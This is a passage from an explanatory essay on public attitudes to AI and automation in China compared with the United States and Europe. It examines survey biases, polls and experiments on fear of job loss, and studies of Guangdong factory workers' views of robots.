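The Chinese government promotes AI, so some poll respondents might think it safer to sound positive about it. Political scientists have studied this kind of concealment with list experiments, which let people express an opinion without revealing it to the interviewer.

The researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees a short list of harmless statements and reports how many are true for them, but not which ones. The other group sees the same list with a sensitive statement added, such as one expressing support for the Communist Party. If the first group averages 1.5 true statements and the second averages 2.1, the extra 0.6 means about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody can tell whether a particular person agrees with it, unless that person agrees with every statement on the list or with none.

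List experiments suggest that Chinese respondents do conceal political opinions. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick found that more than 90% of respondents said they supported the party when asked directly, but list experiments put support at only 50% to 70%. They regard this range as an upper limit, because list experiments may not remove all fear of answering honestly. Their experiments also indicate that about 40% of Chinese citizens stay away from protests against the regime because they fear repression. They advise scholars to stop using direct questions to measure political opinions in China.

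Nicholson and Huang, in *Making the List*, also found that people overstate their trust in the central government, but that a majority does trust it. They found that people overstate their trust in local government too, and their support for removing the limit on presidential terms. The two studies differ more on how legitimate the government is than on whether people exaggerate their support.

If people exaggerated their optimism about AI as much as their support for the party, the true figure would be 20 to 40 points lower than Ipsos reported, or between 45% and 65%. Even 45% is above the American figure of 38%. But if the true figure for the sample were 45%, and the sample represented only 60% of adults while the rest felt as Americans do, the national figure would be 42%, only 4 points above the American one.

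AI is probably a much less sensitive topic than the party, however. A Chinese worker who says that AI will take her job is criticising neither the party nor a leader, and 52% of the Chinese workers Ipsos surveyed said that this was likely. Concealment also varies with the setting. Shen and Truex's *In Search of Self-Censorship* cites a list experiment in Russia that found little evidence that people were exaggerating their approval of Vladimir Putin.

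Pollsters' decisions give some idea of which subjects are sensitive. Ipsos left its items on AI in political advertising and national security out of the Chinese questionnaire. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup dropped a question in 2021 about whether people felt safer than five years earlier, because it was too sensitive to ask in China. When Gallup asked it in 2019, 66% said they felt safer and only 6% less safe, so a question can be too sensitive to ask even when the answers are favourable to the government. Gallup kept its question about whether AI would help or harm, which suggests that AI in general is an acceptable subject, although it doesn't prove that everyone answered frankly.

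Cautious people may also avoid answering. The 28% of Chinese respondents who gave no opinion on AI in 2021 could include some of them, but the share was the same in Sweden and higher in Iceland, at 36%. Chinese respondents also do not approve of every new technology. In the 2019 poll, they were slightly more worried than the world average about genetically modified food, though less worried about AI and nuclear power, according to *British charity research shows people in China feel safer* (2020), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN.

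The evidence here includes no list experiment on attitudes to AI in China, though one would be fairly easy to run. Until someone does, the best guess is that concealment inflates reported optimism in China by well under 20 points. It may affect answers more when the question is whether the government can be trusted to regulate AI.

### Agreeing with whatever the pollster asks

Ipsos's Chinese respondents often agree with both hopeful and worried statements about AI, which may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with any statement. They are 50 points more likely than Americans to say AI excites them and 24 points less likely to say it makes them nervous. If this habit made them 13 points more likely than Americans to agree with any statement, correcting for it would still leave a large difference between the countries, because the gap in excitement would shrink to 37 points while the gap in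 nervousness would widen to 37 points.

The 13-point figure assumes that the two gaps should be equal, which would be true only if nervousness were the exact opposite of excitement. It isn't, since Germans are calm but unenthusiastic. But the figure gives a sense of scale, and it matters most for the finding that Chinese workers are more likely to expect to be replaced. Taking 13 points off the Chinese figure of 52% leaves 39%. If the sample also represents only 60% of adults, and the other 40% answer like Americans, the national figure is about 33%, only eight points above the American one.

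GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) offers another test of whether Chinese respondents simply agree with everything. If they do, a high share should have said the dangers of AI were "very serious". Among respondents from Generation Z (born roughly between the late 1990s and the early 2010s), 13% in China said so, compared with 40% in the United States.

People also use scales differently, and some avoid extreme answers such as "very serious" even when they are worried. The share answering "very serious" was also low in Japan, Thailand and Italy. A Chinese student who thinks the dangers are "somewhat serious" may be as worried as an American who calls them "very serious", so the 27-point difference could overstate the real difference in worry.

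The World Risk Poll question largely avoids both problems because respondents choose between help and harm, with no statement to agree with and no scale to use. In Japan, nearly five times as many people chose help as harm, which suggests that a reluctance to agree may lower the country's scores in the Ipsos polls.

### Wording and translation

A question's meaning can change in translation even when every word is correct. A Chinese word for "nervous", for example, might suggest a milder or stronger feeling than the English one. Gallup has a second person who knows survey methods check each translation, and its interviewers must read out the approved text. These steps catch mistakes but can't guarantee that a word suggests an equally strong feeling in both languages.

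Gallup also tests whether people understand new questions as intended. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, it did this before the 2025 World Risk Poll by interviewing 90 people in eight countries, but China was not one of them.

Differences in what the questions describe probably matter more than translation errors. The World Risk Poll defined AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". Ipsos asks about products and services that use AI, which might make people think of a translation app or a shopping site. People who like the app may not like the idea of a robot that makes its own decisions, so it is unwise to treat the difference between 56% in one poll and 85% in the other as a rise in Chinese optimism.

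But the difference between China and the United States appears with both descriptions, and also when GlobeScan asks about dangers and Edelman asks about trust. For translation to explain the whole pattern, several polling companies would each have had to make an error that made China look more favourable. GlobeScan's error would have had to lower the Chinese figure, because it asks about dangers.

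### Which differences hold up

The most reliable result is that people in China are more hopeful about AI than Americans are. Two random samples show this, using a question that isn't skewed by people's tendency to agree with statements, and the gap is too large for sampling problems alone to explain. The size of the gap is less certain. A difference of 20 to 35 points is easier to defend than the 47 points in the Ipsos poll, although the random samples are several years old and opinion may have changed since.

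The contrast between China and the West as a whole is weaker. Online polls since 2025 show Germans much less enthusiastic than the Chinese, but the 2021 random samples showed no clear difference between the two. German opinion may have soured after ChatGPT appeared, or the online panels may exaggerate the contrast. It is hard to tell which without a newer random sample of China.

The figures on jobs are the least reliable, but the ageing explanation depends on them most. The World Risk Poll asked whether AI would help or harm people in general, so it cannot be used to check either the Chinese belief that AI will improve the job market or the expectation of being replaced. Both findings come from online panels, which probably miss many of the migrant workers whose jobs industrial robots are most likely to affect.

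## Fear of job loss in the United States and Europe: polls and experiments

Opinion on AI and jobs is easier to measure in the West than in China, because Western pollsters still use random samples. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recruits its US respondents from a random selection of home addresses.

Pew surveyed 50,838 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported pessimism about AI's effects on both jobs and economic inequality. The overall share who expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years is 46%, according to *Intelligenza artificiale, il 55% degli italiani teme una perdita di posti* (Pace, 2026). The table adds national figures from *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* ("People around the world say what they expect from AI"), published by the Russian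 news site АПН in 2026.

| Pew, 2026 | Australia | South Korea | United States | Greece | Canada | Britain | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 76% | 76% | 71% | 68% | 61% | 61% | 60% | 55% |

Most people in all these countries expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the share is 16 points higher in the United States than in Italy. Views also differ within southern Europe, with Greeks closer to Americans than to Italians. Nigeria was the only one of the 37 countries where more people expected AI to create jobs (27%) than to destroy them (26%).

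A lower share of people predicting job losses may partly reflect uncertainty rather than confidence about jobs. Laura Silver, one of the Pew researchers, told reporters that a significant share of people in every country did not know how AI would affect employment. Some of the 45% of Italians who did not predict fewer jobs were probably unsure.

### Expecting job losses without worrying about AI

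Countries that expect the most job losses are not always the most worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (October 2025) covered 25 countries, but not China. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea.

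Italians are therefore among the most concerned about AI but less likely than people in many other rich countries to expect job losses. South Koreans share first place for expecting job losses, yet АПН reports that in 2026 more of them were still mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. Ipsos found a similar mix of excitement and expected replacement in China.

South Korea is also a useful test of the ageing explanation. It has a very low birth rate and more robots per manufacturing worker than any other major economy, so its people have as much reason as anyone to see machines as a substitute for missing workers. Yet three in four expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. So if ageing makes South Koreans calmer about AI, it is not because they expect there to be enough work.

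Pew's Moira Fagan offers a different explanation for the contrast between richer and poorer countries in The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). People in richer countries have heard more about AI, and those who have heard more are more likely to expect it to eliminate jobs. This may help explain why Nigerians are more hopeful than Americans, but it explains differences within the West poorly. More than half of Italians say they have heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 48% of Americans, yet Italians are much less pessimistic about jobs.

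In a European Commission survey of 18 member states in spring 2026, fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated respondents (Stan, 2026, *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*). Pew also found that in Sweden and France, people aged 18 to 34 were more likely than those over 50 to expect job losses. Sweden's younger generation is worried even though the country is fairly optimistic about AI, with Swedes about as hopeful as Germans in the random samples of 2021.

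Stan describes the European picture as the same as the American one. That is fair for the age pattern but not for the overall level of pessimism, because the French and Italian figures are far below the American one. European workers may also have less experience of using AI at work, since only about 27% in the Commission's survey do so.

### Young Americans have become as pessimistic as their parents

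In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 American adults about AI, repeating questions from earlier years. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% were not sure.

| Pew, US adults | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
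|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs, 2024 | 61% | 66% | 69% | 58% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs, 2026 | 73% | 74% | 72% | 63% |
| More concerned than excited, 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| More concerned than excited, 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Fear for jobs does not seem to explain concern about AI in every age group. Among adults under 30, the expectation of job losses rose by 12 points over two years and concern about AI rose by 16. But Americans aged 50 to 64 became 9 points less concerned over the same period, although they were no less likely to expect job losses. People over 65, most of whom have stopped working, are the least likely to expect job losses and the most concerned about AI.

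Americans' concern about AI is partly about things other than job loss. McClain and Park report that younger adults tend to think AI will make creativity and human connection rarer.

In 18 of the 25 countries in its 2025 survey, Pew found that older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI. If views within each age group stayed the same, a population with more old people would be slightly more worried about AI. For ageing to make the public more favourable, it would have to change people's views enough to outweigh this effect.

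Overall concern about AI in the United States rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. Most of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT appeared. But expectations of job losses were still rising in 2026.

### Fear for one's own job

Far fewer people fear for their own jobs than for jobs in general. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) reports an early 2019 survey of 3,066 people in the United States and 2,081 in Germany, all aged 18 to 55 and either working or looking for work. In both countries, more than half expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and only about 10% expected them to lower it. Just over a quarter were concerned about becoming unemployed themselves within five years.

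These answers are consistent. If automation eliminated one job in ten, unemployment would rise sharply, but nine in ten workers would keep their jobs. The gap between the two fears would be irrational only if nearly everyone expected to be among the nine in ten who kept their jobs.

Arntz and colleagues found that people's answers about their own prospects were closely related to the kind of job they had, but their answers about total unemployment were not. In the United States, answers about total unemployment depended more on politics, and left-wing respondents were more worried than right-wing ones with similar jobs and backgrounds. In Germany, political preferences were not as strongly linked to views of automation.

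Americans who tell Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs are partly expressing a political outlook, which complicates comparisons with China. Chinese respondents who predict a better job market may likewise be expressing general confidence in their country's direction, and their answers may be a poor measure of how secure they feel in their own jobs.

In the Ipsos poll, Germans were as calm about AI as the Chinese. This is probably not because they think automation is harmless to employment, since most German workers in the 2019 survey believed the opposite. They may expect gradual change or trust that they personally will cope. However, the survey took place well before ChatGPT appeared, and German opinion may have changed.

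Asking people for a probability measures personal fear more precisely. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 American workers and jobseekers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%, and almost 40% of respondents put their own risk above 50%.

The 35% figure is roughly in line with the Ipsos poll, in which a quarter of American workers expected AI to replace their job within five years. If the risk is the same every year, a 35% chance over ten years is about a 19% chance over five. However, one survey asked for a probability and the other asked whether replacement was likely.

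In Golin and Rauh, American workers in food preparation, transport and warehouse-type jobs put their risk from automation at nearly 50% on average, while those in education, social services and protective services such as policing put it below 25%. Less educated and younger workers saw more risk, as in the Commission's survey. Among the top tenth of earners, those under 40 put their risk at nearly 50%, compared with less than 30% for older ones. Most of these younger high earners had not yet used a chatbot at work when they were surveyed.

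### How people respond to bad news about their jobs

Polls cannot show whether fear of automation changes people's political views. Someone who fears replacement may also be poorer, less adaptable or more left-wing, and any of these could explain a preference for higher taxes. Experiments avoid this problem by giving information to a randomly chosen part of the sample. Because the choice is random, researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the information.

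Golin and Rauh first asked respondents for their own estimate of the risk. They then told a randomly chosen half the average estimate for people in the same narrow occupation, from a May 2020 survey of workers. For example, if the average for drivers were 45%, a driver who had put his risk at 20% would get bad news of 25 points, while one who had said 70% would get good news.

Some treated respondents heard that the number came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and others that it came from people like them in similar jobs. Both descriptions referred to the same data, which Oxford economists had analysed. The number was an average of workers' opinions, so the experiment measures how people react to a perceived risk, whether or not that perception is accurate.

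Workers wanted more redistribution after learning that their risk was higher than they had estimated. Those who saw a risk 50 to 100 points above their own estimate raised their preferred average income tax rate by 4 percentage points and more than doubled the universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) that they wanted. Bad news also made people more likely to say they would join a union and less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election. Good news had weaker effects.

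The effect on preferred tax rates is much smaller than an ordinary poll would suggest. In the group that received no information, workers with no fear of displacement wanted an average tax rate below 15%, while those certain of displacement wanted about 33%. If fear caused that whole difference, and people fully believed the number they saw, a risk 50 to 100 points higher than they had expected should have raised their preferred rate by roughly 9 to 18 points, but it rose by only 4. Some respondents may have doubted the number, but much of the link between fear and political views probably exists because workers who fear displacement also differ from other workers in other ways.

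The information did not make workers significantly more willing to retrain or change occupation. People who learned that their jobs were at greater risk looked to the state and unions for protection. The response may be different in China, where many respondents to the Tencent and Fudan survey worried about losing out to more skilled users of AI, but the survey did not test what they would do about it.

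Other experiments have had different effects on support for policies. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Anelli and colleagues (2025) in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. People may think about the machine when they see it do their work, and about the income they might need when they are given a probability of job loss.

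### Reassuring people with research

Arntz and colleagues tested whether research findings could calm people. One randomly assigned group read that digital technologies create jobs as well as replace them, and that a 2018 study across several countries had found no net effect of robots on employment. Another group read that the same study had found that robots reduce low-skilled workers' share of employment. A control group received neither message.

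The message about total employment reduced concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a typical respondent from the 50th percentile of worry to about the 44th. The effect is small but seems to have lasted, since the researchers found no rebound in a follow-up survey. The message about low-skilled workers had little effect, probably because around 90% of respondents already expected automation to affect workers unequally.

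The reassuring message calmed people, but its effect on their politics depended on how they already viewed technology. Optimists became less supportive of government intervention, while people with neutral views became somewhat more supportive. Pessimists became less worried about unemployment but did not change their views on policy.

The experiment is good evidence that some people were more worried than the research of the time justified. It is weaker evidence about fears of AI in 2026, because the reassuring study was about industrial robots, which cannot draft a contract or write software. An office worker could accept its findings and still reasonably worry about how language models will affect her job.

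Armstrong and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries for *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024). More of the workers thought new technologies were good for their safety, pay and autonomy than thought they were bad. In an experiment within the survey, the prospect of financial incentives improved workers' views of automation, while the prospect of more say in how employers use it had no significant effect.

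This fits the difference between fearing for jobs in general and fearing for one's own. Workers who can see how they would share in the gains have less reason to object to a machine. But a bonus in a survey is hypothetical, and workers might be more sceptical if their own manager promised one.

### Blaming foreigners for what machines did

The political scientist Nicole Wu argues in *Misattributed Blame?* (2022) that Americans tend to blame immigrants and workers abroad for economic losses and to discount the role of technology. Using a 2016 national election survey, she found that workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want tighter limits on immigration, even after she accounted for the usual explanations for such views.

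Wu's evidence is a correlation, so other explanations are possible. A machine operator in Ohio may work in an industry that faces both robots and Chinese imports, and may be right to resent the imports. It is also hard to infer from a worker's views on trade what he believes caused a layoff. But a second line of research supports the same conclusion. Borwein and colleagues (2024), cited by Battiston and colleagues, found that offshoring drives support for candidates who promise to protect workers, but that automation and AI do not have the same effect.

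If Wu is right, polls about machines miss part of the political reaction to them in the West. A worker who loses his job to automation may tell a pollster that he has nothing against robots and then vote for tariffs. Western publics would then look more tolerant of automation in surveys than in their political behaviour, and the difference from China could be larger or smaller than it appears in polls, depending on whom Chinese workers blame for job losses.

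People probably blame the wrong cause for job losses less often now than in 2016. Seven in ten Americans tell Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs, so most at least recognise technology as a possible cause. AI that answers customers' emails in a worker's own office is also easier to notice than a robot in a distant factory.

### Why AI has not divided Western voters

Despite widespread pessimism about jobs, political parties in Europe and the United States said little about AI and automation in their platforms or social media posts, according to Battiston and colleagues. To find out why, the researchers ran an experiment in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

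The researchers first measured what people knew and expected. Only about 12% of the control group came within five of the actual number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most people guessed too high. Two-thirds expected AI to reduce employment, and 61% expected industrial robots to do so. But when asked an open question about the effects on the labour market, only 37% gave a pessimistic answer, and 30% said they did not know or gave an unclassifiable answer. People who have to give an estimate may therefore sound surer of job losses than they are.

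Almost two-thirds of the control group wanted politicians to intervene. The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised protection. The balanced statement combined the two. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points compared with the control group.

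| Statement read | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The pessimistic statement had a larger effect than the optimistic one, and the balanced statement made people more pessimistic. Golin and Rauh found a similar imbalance between the effects of bad and good news. A politician who tries to reassure voters by mentioning both the risks and the benefits of AI could leave them more worried.

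All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution. Simply mentioning the subject may make people think about who will lose. The optimistic and balanced statements also raised support for innovation tax credits by a little over three points, so people did not see promoting AI and protecting workers as conflicting aims.

Participants could then support a real petition on Change.org, and 45% of the control group were willing to sign one. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement lowered willingness by about three percentage points. The statements also brought opinions closer together, because people who were initially hopeful responded more to the pessimistic statement and people who were initially gloomy responded more to the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians gain little from campaigning on AI, because it neither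 mobilises supporters nor polarises the public.

That conclusion is plausible, but it relies heavily on a three-point effect. Only about 3% of participants (roughly 340 people) signed a petition, although 43% had said they would. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The results on real behaviour therefore come from a small and unusually motivated group. Reading a made-up speech once is also very different from following a campaign in which parties repeat a message for months and opponents attack it.

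Opinion has also shifted since the experiment, especially among young Americans. The issue did not mobilise voters in late 2024, but it could when more of them have a friend or child who cannot find a first job.

### What might carry over to China

The three information experiments show that short messages can change beliefs about job losses, usually modestly, and that their effects on political demands depend on people's prior beliefs. All the participants were American, German or Italian, so the same messages may not have the same effects in China.

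Information changes attitudes more when it is surprising. In the Ipsos poll, Chinese workers were twice as likely as Americans to expect AI to replace their current job. If that difference is real, many Chinese workers already think their jobs are at high risk, so a warning might hardly change their attitudes. A message that robots do not reduce total employment might also have little effect, since more than half of Chinese respondents already expect AI to improve the job market.

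A Chinese version of the experiment would also need to measure different outcomes. Golin and Rauh found that frightened American workers were more willing to join a union, but Chinese unions all belong to one official federation, so joining one is a different kind of act. Voting in a presidential election has no direct equivalent in China. Researchers could instead ask workers whether they would look for another employer, return to their home village or complain to the local labour bureau.

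The Western results give a rough idea of how much favourable messages can change attitudes. The optimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment made people only about three points less likely to mention job losses, whereas the gap between Chinese and American optimism is 20 to 35 points. Years of hopeful news coverage could have a much larger effect than one statement, but people would also compare that coverage with what happens to them and their colleagues at work.

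## What Chinese factory workers say: surveys and interviews in Guangdong

Online polls tend to miss factory workers, so researchers have reached them through employers in Guangdong, the southern province that accounted for 26% of China's exports in 2018 and whose factories were among the first in the country to automate. *Little to Lose* (Wu and Sun, 2025) is the largest of these studies and covered 19 cities. It combined surveys of 2,445 production workers and more than 600 firms with interviews at 76 companies and visits to 34 factories.

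The article came out in March 2025, but the fieldwork took place just before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the answers are about seven years old. They concern robots and other factory machinery and predate ChatGPT.

### Lighter and safer work

About 36% of the workers, roughly 880 people, said their department had introduced industrial robots. Wu and Sun asked those who had experienced automation what it had changed.

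| Reported effect of automation | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Physical effort | 63% | 5% |
| Danger | 54% | 7% |
| Working environment | 45% | 4% |
| Interest of the work | 35% | 9% |
| Pay | 28% | 7% |

In the interviews, many workers praised the driverless vehicles that now carry heavy loads around the plant. Some machines need a cool, dust-free room, so the people who work beside them get relief from Guangdong's long, humid summers. The work is not always more interesting. A worker in a semiconductor factory who used to do every step by hand now presses the same buttons over and over, but finds it easier.

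Workers seldom mentioned wages or unemployment unless asked, even though Wu and Sun began each interview by saying they wanted to know how new technology had affected employment.

The pay figures are harder to interpret because wages in the region were rising anyway. The starting salary for one interviewee's position rose by half between 2008 and 2018. Some of the 28% would probably have had a pay rise without robots.

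Only 2% of all the workers said they had been laid off or reassigned because of technological change in the previous two years, but 47% believed their job could be automated within the next five to ten years. Ipsos, which asked a slightly different question, also found Chinese workers who expected to be replaced but liked the technology. Wu and Sun's survey suggests that this combination of views is not limited to educated city people on online panels.

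### Factories that could not keep their workers

About 93% of the firms had trouble recruiting, and nearly 90% reported a labour shortage. A human resources manager said the city's annual job fair after Chinese New Year used to fill a sports arena, but turnout halved in 2015 and again in 2016. The manager had just come back from a month-long recruiting trip to north-east China.

Many firms also struggled to keep their workers. Managers at a state-owned maker of car electronics said the company lost 50% to 60% of its production workers every year and that they would be happy with 30%.

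High turnover lets a factory replace people with machines without dismissing anyone. Firms estimated that their most common type of robot system could replace 4.2 workers on average. A factory with 100 line workers that loses half of them each year loses about four a month, so it could install one such system every month and leave the vacancies unfilled. Some firms told Wu and Sun they preferred to do this because layoffs might cause labour disputes. About 87% of firms said automation had led to no layoffs, but many of them may still have needed fewer workers. The people who lose out are those the factory would otherwise have hired, and they are hard to find and interview.

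It is less clear how much of the shortage came from ageing, since workers who quit after six months have usually not retired. In *Replacing Humans with Machines*, Huang traces firms' difficulties partly to other regions that drew workers away and partly to the insecurity of migrant life. In Made in China Journal's *Robot Threat or Robot Dividend?*, Huang writes that media and company representatives used talk of shortages to play down automation's effects on workers.

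Still, complaints about labour shortages have continued. A member of Wu and Sun's team returned to Guangdong in 2023 and surveyed about 1,070 manufacturers. Some 71.6% reported at least some shortage, even though youth unemployment was very high that year.

### Why migrants have less to lose

Wu and Sun expected workers to differ in how much they worry about machines, even on the same production line. Based on the interviews, they argue that worry depends on a worker's options for leaving the job as well as on the machine.

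Hukou affects these options from birth, because children inherit it from their parents. Transferring it to a big city is notoriously difficult. A local hukou gives a family access to the city's public schools, subsidised housing and minimum-income payments, while most migrants have to cover their own costs. One migrant worker was paying 6,000 yuan a term, about a month's pay for an unskilled worker at the same firm, for the cheapest private school in the city. A public school in the worker's home town cost 47 yuan a year.

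Migrants also tend to get worse terms for the same work. They are less likely than locals to have a formal contract. In Shenzhen, an employer had to contribute 6% of a local employee's salary to medical insurance, but could buy a migrant a cheaper policy for 0.4% or 0.5% of salary.

Many other jobs look no worse to workers whose current job offers little besides a wage. Migrants told Wu and Sun that they might deliver food, drive for a ride-hailing service, or sell insurance or property. They have already left home once and can do so again, and many have family land to fall back on.

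Local workers with contracts and full insurance have more to lose if robots replace them. They would lose their school places and subsidies if they moved to another city, so they have to look for new work nearby. Employers there can hire migrants for less, because the rules that protect local workers also make them more expensive to hire. Migrants are less worried about robots, largely because the system treats them badly and so leaves them with less to lose.

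### A local and a migrant on the same line

To test this, Wu and Sun asked workers how worried they would be about losing their job if their firm automated. They also asked how easy it would be to find another job with similar pay. They then estimated three equations, which also took account of age, gender, education, years at the firm and several features of the firm:

- The first predicts how easy a worker thinks it would be to find a similar job, based on whether the worker is a migrant.
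- The second predicts worry from migrant status and the ease of finding a job together.
- The third predicts worry from migrant status without using the answer about finding a job.

This is a mediation analysis. The third equation gives the total difference in worry between migrants and locals, and the first two split it into the part explained by beliefs about finding another job and the rest.

According to the results in *Little to Lose*, migrants are 0.119 points less worried than similar locals, and about 30% of that difference runs through the ease of finding a job. Migrants score 0.080 points higher on ease of finding a job, and each extra point goes with 0.425 points less worry, which accounts for 0.034 points of the difference. The remaining 0.085 points are due to other reasons.

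A local and a migrant might both be 34-year-old men with the same schooling and the same number of years on the same line. If the model predicts that the local will score 2.50 for ease and 3.00 for worry, it predicts 2.58 for the migrant's ease. That higher ease score lowers his predicted worry to about 2.97, and the other differences between migrants and locals lower it further, to 2.88.

This difference is small, about what we would see if 12 in every 100 migrants gave an answer one step calmer than locals did and the rest answered like locals. Wu and Sun call the effect modest and compare it to the effect of one more level of education.

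The 30% is also very uncertain. The published standard error gives a rough 95% range of 0.003 to 0.065 points for the part of the hukou difference explained by exit options, which is anywhere from almost none of the difference to more than half. The survey may understate the role of exit options, because the question was only about finding a job with similar pay. A migrant who could go home and live off family land might answer that such a job would be hard to find and still not be very worried.

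The link between worry and the ease of finding another job matters more to the ageing explanation than hukou does. A one-point difference in ease is associated with a difference in worry more than three times as large as the one associated with being a migrant. If a shrinking workforce makes it easier to find another job, ageing could make all workers less worried about machines, even if they have never thought about demography.

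But the survey measured workers' expectations of finding a new job and their worry about robots at the same time, so the link may not be causal. A cheerful person may expect to find a new job easily and also not worry about robots. Migrants also differ from locals in ways the survey did not measure, such as the confidence it takes to leave home for a distant factory. Workers who already planned to leave their firm were more worried than the others, which goes against the argument because they should have had the least to fear from a robot. Perhaps the worry was why they planned to leave.

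### Who chose the workers

Wu and Sun could not draw a random sample because they had to distribute the questionnaires through local offices of a government bureau. They set quotas instead, aiming for at least 50 firms in each of the three most developed cities, 30 in each of the next eight and 20 in each of the rest, with a mix of industries, sizes and types of owner. At least four production workers at each firm answered the worker survey. The resulting percentages may not hold for Guangdong as a whole, let alone China.

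Because the bureau was involved, hardly any firm refused to take part, which is rare in surveys of companies. But workers may hesitate to complain on a form that came through a government office and their employer. Wu and Sun argue that if the bureau had tried to skew the data, it would have exaggerated the harm to workers, which is the opposite of what they found.

Local officials at the time had targets for replacing workers with robots. In *Ya-Wen Lei on her book "The Gilded Cage"* (Jay, 2024), the Harvard sociologist recalls managers and officials colluding to improve the statistics on how many workers robots had replaced. Officials with such targets might want to overstate the number of workers replaced, but they would also have reason to understate the harm to those workers.

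A more serious problem is that the worker survey included only people with factory jobs, so someone who had lost one to a robot and now delivered food could not be among the 2%. Wu and Sun acknowledge this gap but think it made little difference, because demand was growing and factories were short of staff, so few people would have stayed out of work for long. This is plausible for the years just before the pandemic, but a new job may pay less than the old one, and the survey could not detect that either.

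### What other researchers saw in the factories

Naubahar Sharif and Yu Huang did speak to people who had lost their jobs to automation. In late 2015 they observed and interviewed staff at eight firms that used robots and four that supplied them in Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong. *Upgrading the Workshop of the World* describes a factory that cut its production lines from 20 workers to three and moved the others to quality control, a job that machines may also soon take over. A maker of bicycle and motorcycle helmets went from 93 workers to 36 while doubling productivity and reducing defects. At the four firms for which Huang had figures from before and after automation, production-line staff fell by 67% to 85%.

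Like Wu and Sun, they found that automation made work safer. Workers agreed that factories had to become cleaner and less dangerous to attract young people. But many felt disposable, and some found that their skills had lost value. In *Industrial Automation in China's "Workshop of the World"*, Sharif and Huang (2019) report that automation deskilled and displaced workers, though some firms trained workers for better jobs. They also found that competition did more than subsidies to make firms automate.

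The difference from Wu and Sun's results comes partly from the choice of factories. Sharif and Huang picked twelve firms, several of which had automated heavily, whereas many firms in Wu and Sun's larger survey had bought little or no automation equipment. Such deep cuts did happen in the same province, a few years before most workers told Wu and Sun that things were going well, but twelve firms cannot show how common the cuts were.

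Lei (2022) interviewed 92 people in Guangdong between 2017 and 2019, including local officials, managers of electronics firms, and current and former workers. In *Upgrading China through Automation*, Lei concludes that most low-skilled workers saw automation as good for national progress, although government policy helped them least. Their reasons resemble those of the many Chinese respondents in the Ipsos poll who expect AI to help the national economy. Pride in national progress need not depend on a belief that China is running short of people.

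Views also varied with age. In a summary also titled *Upgrading China Through Automation*, Than (2021) reports that workers in their twenties were confident they could learn to operate robots or find work through delivery and ride-hailing platforms. Those in their thirties worried most because they had children to support. Workers in their forties were indifferent because their children had grown up and they planned to retire to their home towns soon.

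Wu and Sun found no relationship between age and worry, but the two results are compatible. They tested whether worry rises or falls steadily with age, and that test could easily miss a peak in the middle of the age range. Workers in their forties may not stay indifferent, because they now face a higher retirement age.

The electronics managers Lei interviewed were much less impressed by robots than the officials were. Phones and other devices had become so delicate that they still had to be assembled by hand, and factories had to redesign the line every few months for a new model. Managers said that moving production to countries such as Vietnam had cut more jobs in Guangdong than robots had. If they were right, workers may have been calm about robots partly because they accurately judged what robots could do at the time.

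Officials were also calm because they expected migrants to return home if machines took their jobs. That option reassured workers in Wu and Sun's interviews, and it allowed local governments to ignore the consequences of displacement.

### Fewer jobs and lower hourly pay where robots spread

Economists have used household data to look for losses that factory surveys miss. In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) followed 7,098 non-farm wage workers from 2010 to 2016. They used the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey that interviews the same people every two years, including those who have lost their jobs.

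The researchers first estimated how exposed each city was to robots. For example, a city where many people worked in car plants in 2000 counted as more exposed once carmakers across China started buying robots. They then compared the same workers over time as exposure rose faster in some cities than in others.

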